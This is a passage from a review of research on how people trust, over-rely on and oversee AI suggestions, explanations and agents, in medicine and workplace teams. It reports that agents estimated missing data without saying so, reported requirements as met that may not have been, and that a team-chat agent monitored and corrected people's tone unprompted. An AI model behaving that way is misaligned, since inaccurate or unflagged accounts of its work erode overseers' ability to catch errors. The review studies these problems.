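Professional knowledge offers less protection when an agent suggests an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

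| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but much less than one might expect given that they could examine the image themselves. The experiment did not compare displays with and without reasons for the suggestion, so it does not show whether transparency would reduce these errors.

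*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. Others found under-reliance, including trust that collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make mistakes, even when its overall performance was as good as expected. In two studies, adding explanations or better integrating the AI into clinicians' work did not change how much they relied on it.

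### An agent in the team chat

The agents in these experiments each had one job. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied a more versatile agent in real teams at a large technology company. Team Agent, which uses a language model, joined more than 20 teams over five months. It could answer questions, file software bugs, schedule meetings and comment on documents, often without being asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, most of them software engineers.

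Team Agent's abilities were so uneven that people found it hard to know when to trust it. One participant said that agents could be excellent at finding software faults and still get "all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people. Team Agent found obscure bugs, but it also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, cited old notes as if they were current and shared a link to an unfinished poster. Its skill at hard tasks was not a reason to expect competence at easier ones, as it usually would be with a human colleague.

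People also could not see how the agent worked. One participant, who called it a "black box", said it would agree to respond less often but gave no sign of where it had stored the instruction. People therefore could not tell whether a correction would last. Some teams dealt with this by giving the agent small, low-risk tasks, as they would a new employee. Several participants wanted agents to earn the right to act unprompted. One participant who felt the agent had been "thrust upon us" was much less tolerant of its interruptions.

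Participants were just as divided about whether Team Agent was a teammate. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a participant from another said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Its friendly messages and emojis made it seem more trustworthy to some people, but others found them fake.

The agent's presence in team chat also made some people guarded. It sometimes sent them private messages about their tone, including one about a sarcastic joke that it had taken seriously. One participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time", and another compared the agent to "big brother". Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. Qadri and colleagues point out that the company's email and chat systems collected much the same data. People seem to have been bothered by the agent visibly reading and judging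 what they wrote, rather than by the data collection itself.

When the agent reacted to a request for help, even this small signal led colleagues to assume that someone was dealing with the problem, so they did not reply. An agent's activity can therefore mislead people even when it is fully visible.

This is the only one of these studies in which people depended on an agent for their daily work. But the evidence is what they remembered and felt. The researchers chose people for their different opinions, so the interviews cannot show how common each reaction was. One participant thought their team was using the chat less, but the researchers did not check this against the chat records. Everyone also used the same agent, so the study cannot show whether a more transparent one would have led to better-calibrated trust.

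### Reasons on request

The Recommender filled in a fixed display from its own calculations, whereas a language model can write a new explanation in ordinary language whenever someone asks. It can do this for almost any answer, and can make a convincing case for a wrong one. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation but no better informed about its real basis. A language model can also sound confident and warm regardless of its competence.

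Physicians seem to want reasons for a model's answers. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), they were often sceptical of a language model because it did not show how it had gathered the evidence for a diagnosis, even though many of its diagnoses were right. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked answers by how willing they would be to rely on them. They ranked the answer from the model GPT-o3 first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, but in only one of the 50 where they rejected its reasoning.

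Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were sometimes swayed by a reasoning agent's wrong suggestions and sometimes ignored its right ones. People can sensibly rely on good reasoning if it is a sign of a good answer. To test whether stated reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers need to show it with some answers they know are wrong.

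*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did this with difficult science and mathematics problems, using high-school graduates who could mostly follow an argument but not solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before it answers. Other groups saw a summary of the trace, arguments for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns give sensitivity and response bias, calculated from each group's overall percentages.

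| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper concludes that people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones only when they saw the arguments for and against. The d′ values do not support this, because d′ improved about as much with the full trace. The two conditions differed in bias. The trace made people more inclined to accept any answer, so they recognised more right answers but caught no more wrong ones. The Recommender's fuller display produced the same pattern.

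Seeing both sides may have helped people catch errors, but the evidence is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People's opinions were a poor guide to the explanations' fidelity. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how it reached its answer.

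Some flaws in stated reasoning are also much easier to miss than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 online workers each read an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people said it contained an error, compared with 66% when it included invented details and only 39% when it left out an important step. About 16% reported an error in sound reasoning.

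Missing steps are a particular concern because Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in the reasoning such models normally produce. Readers can spot a contradiction from the text alone, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should be there. The controllers had that knowledge, so they could tell that Hawk had failed to release an aircraft.

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they trusted the system. If half of readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, the estimated effect means about 38% would do so when it was confident. But the estimate also includes explanations without errors, so confident wording may have made people more reluctant to report errors in general rather than worse at finding them. Asking people directly about errors probably also made them read more critically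 than they would at work.

Agents that carry out long tasks produce much more text to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent that lists its actions and its reasons for them, with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had experience with such agents or were familiar with them.

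In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants checked finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flow chart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan will not reveal the mistake.

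The researchers then added the checklist to the full list of actions, linked the two, and compared this display with the original. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both of the extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one.

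More worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). This estimate is uncertain because there were only 11 such judgements per display, but the checklist may explain the difference. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick.
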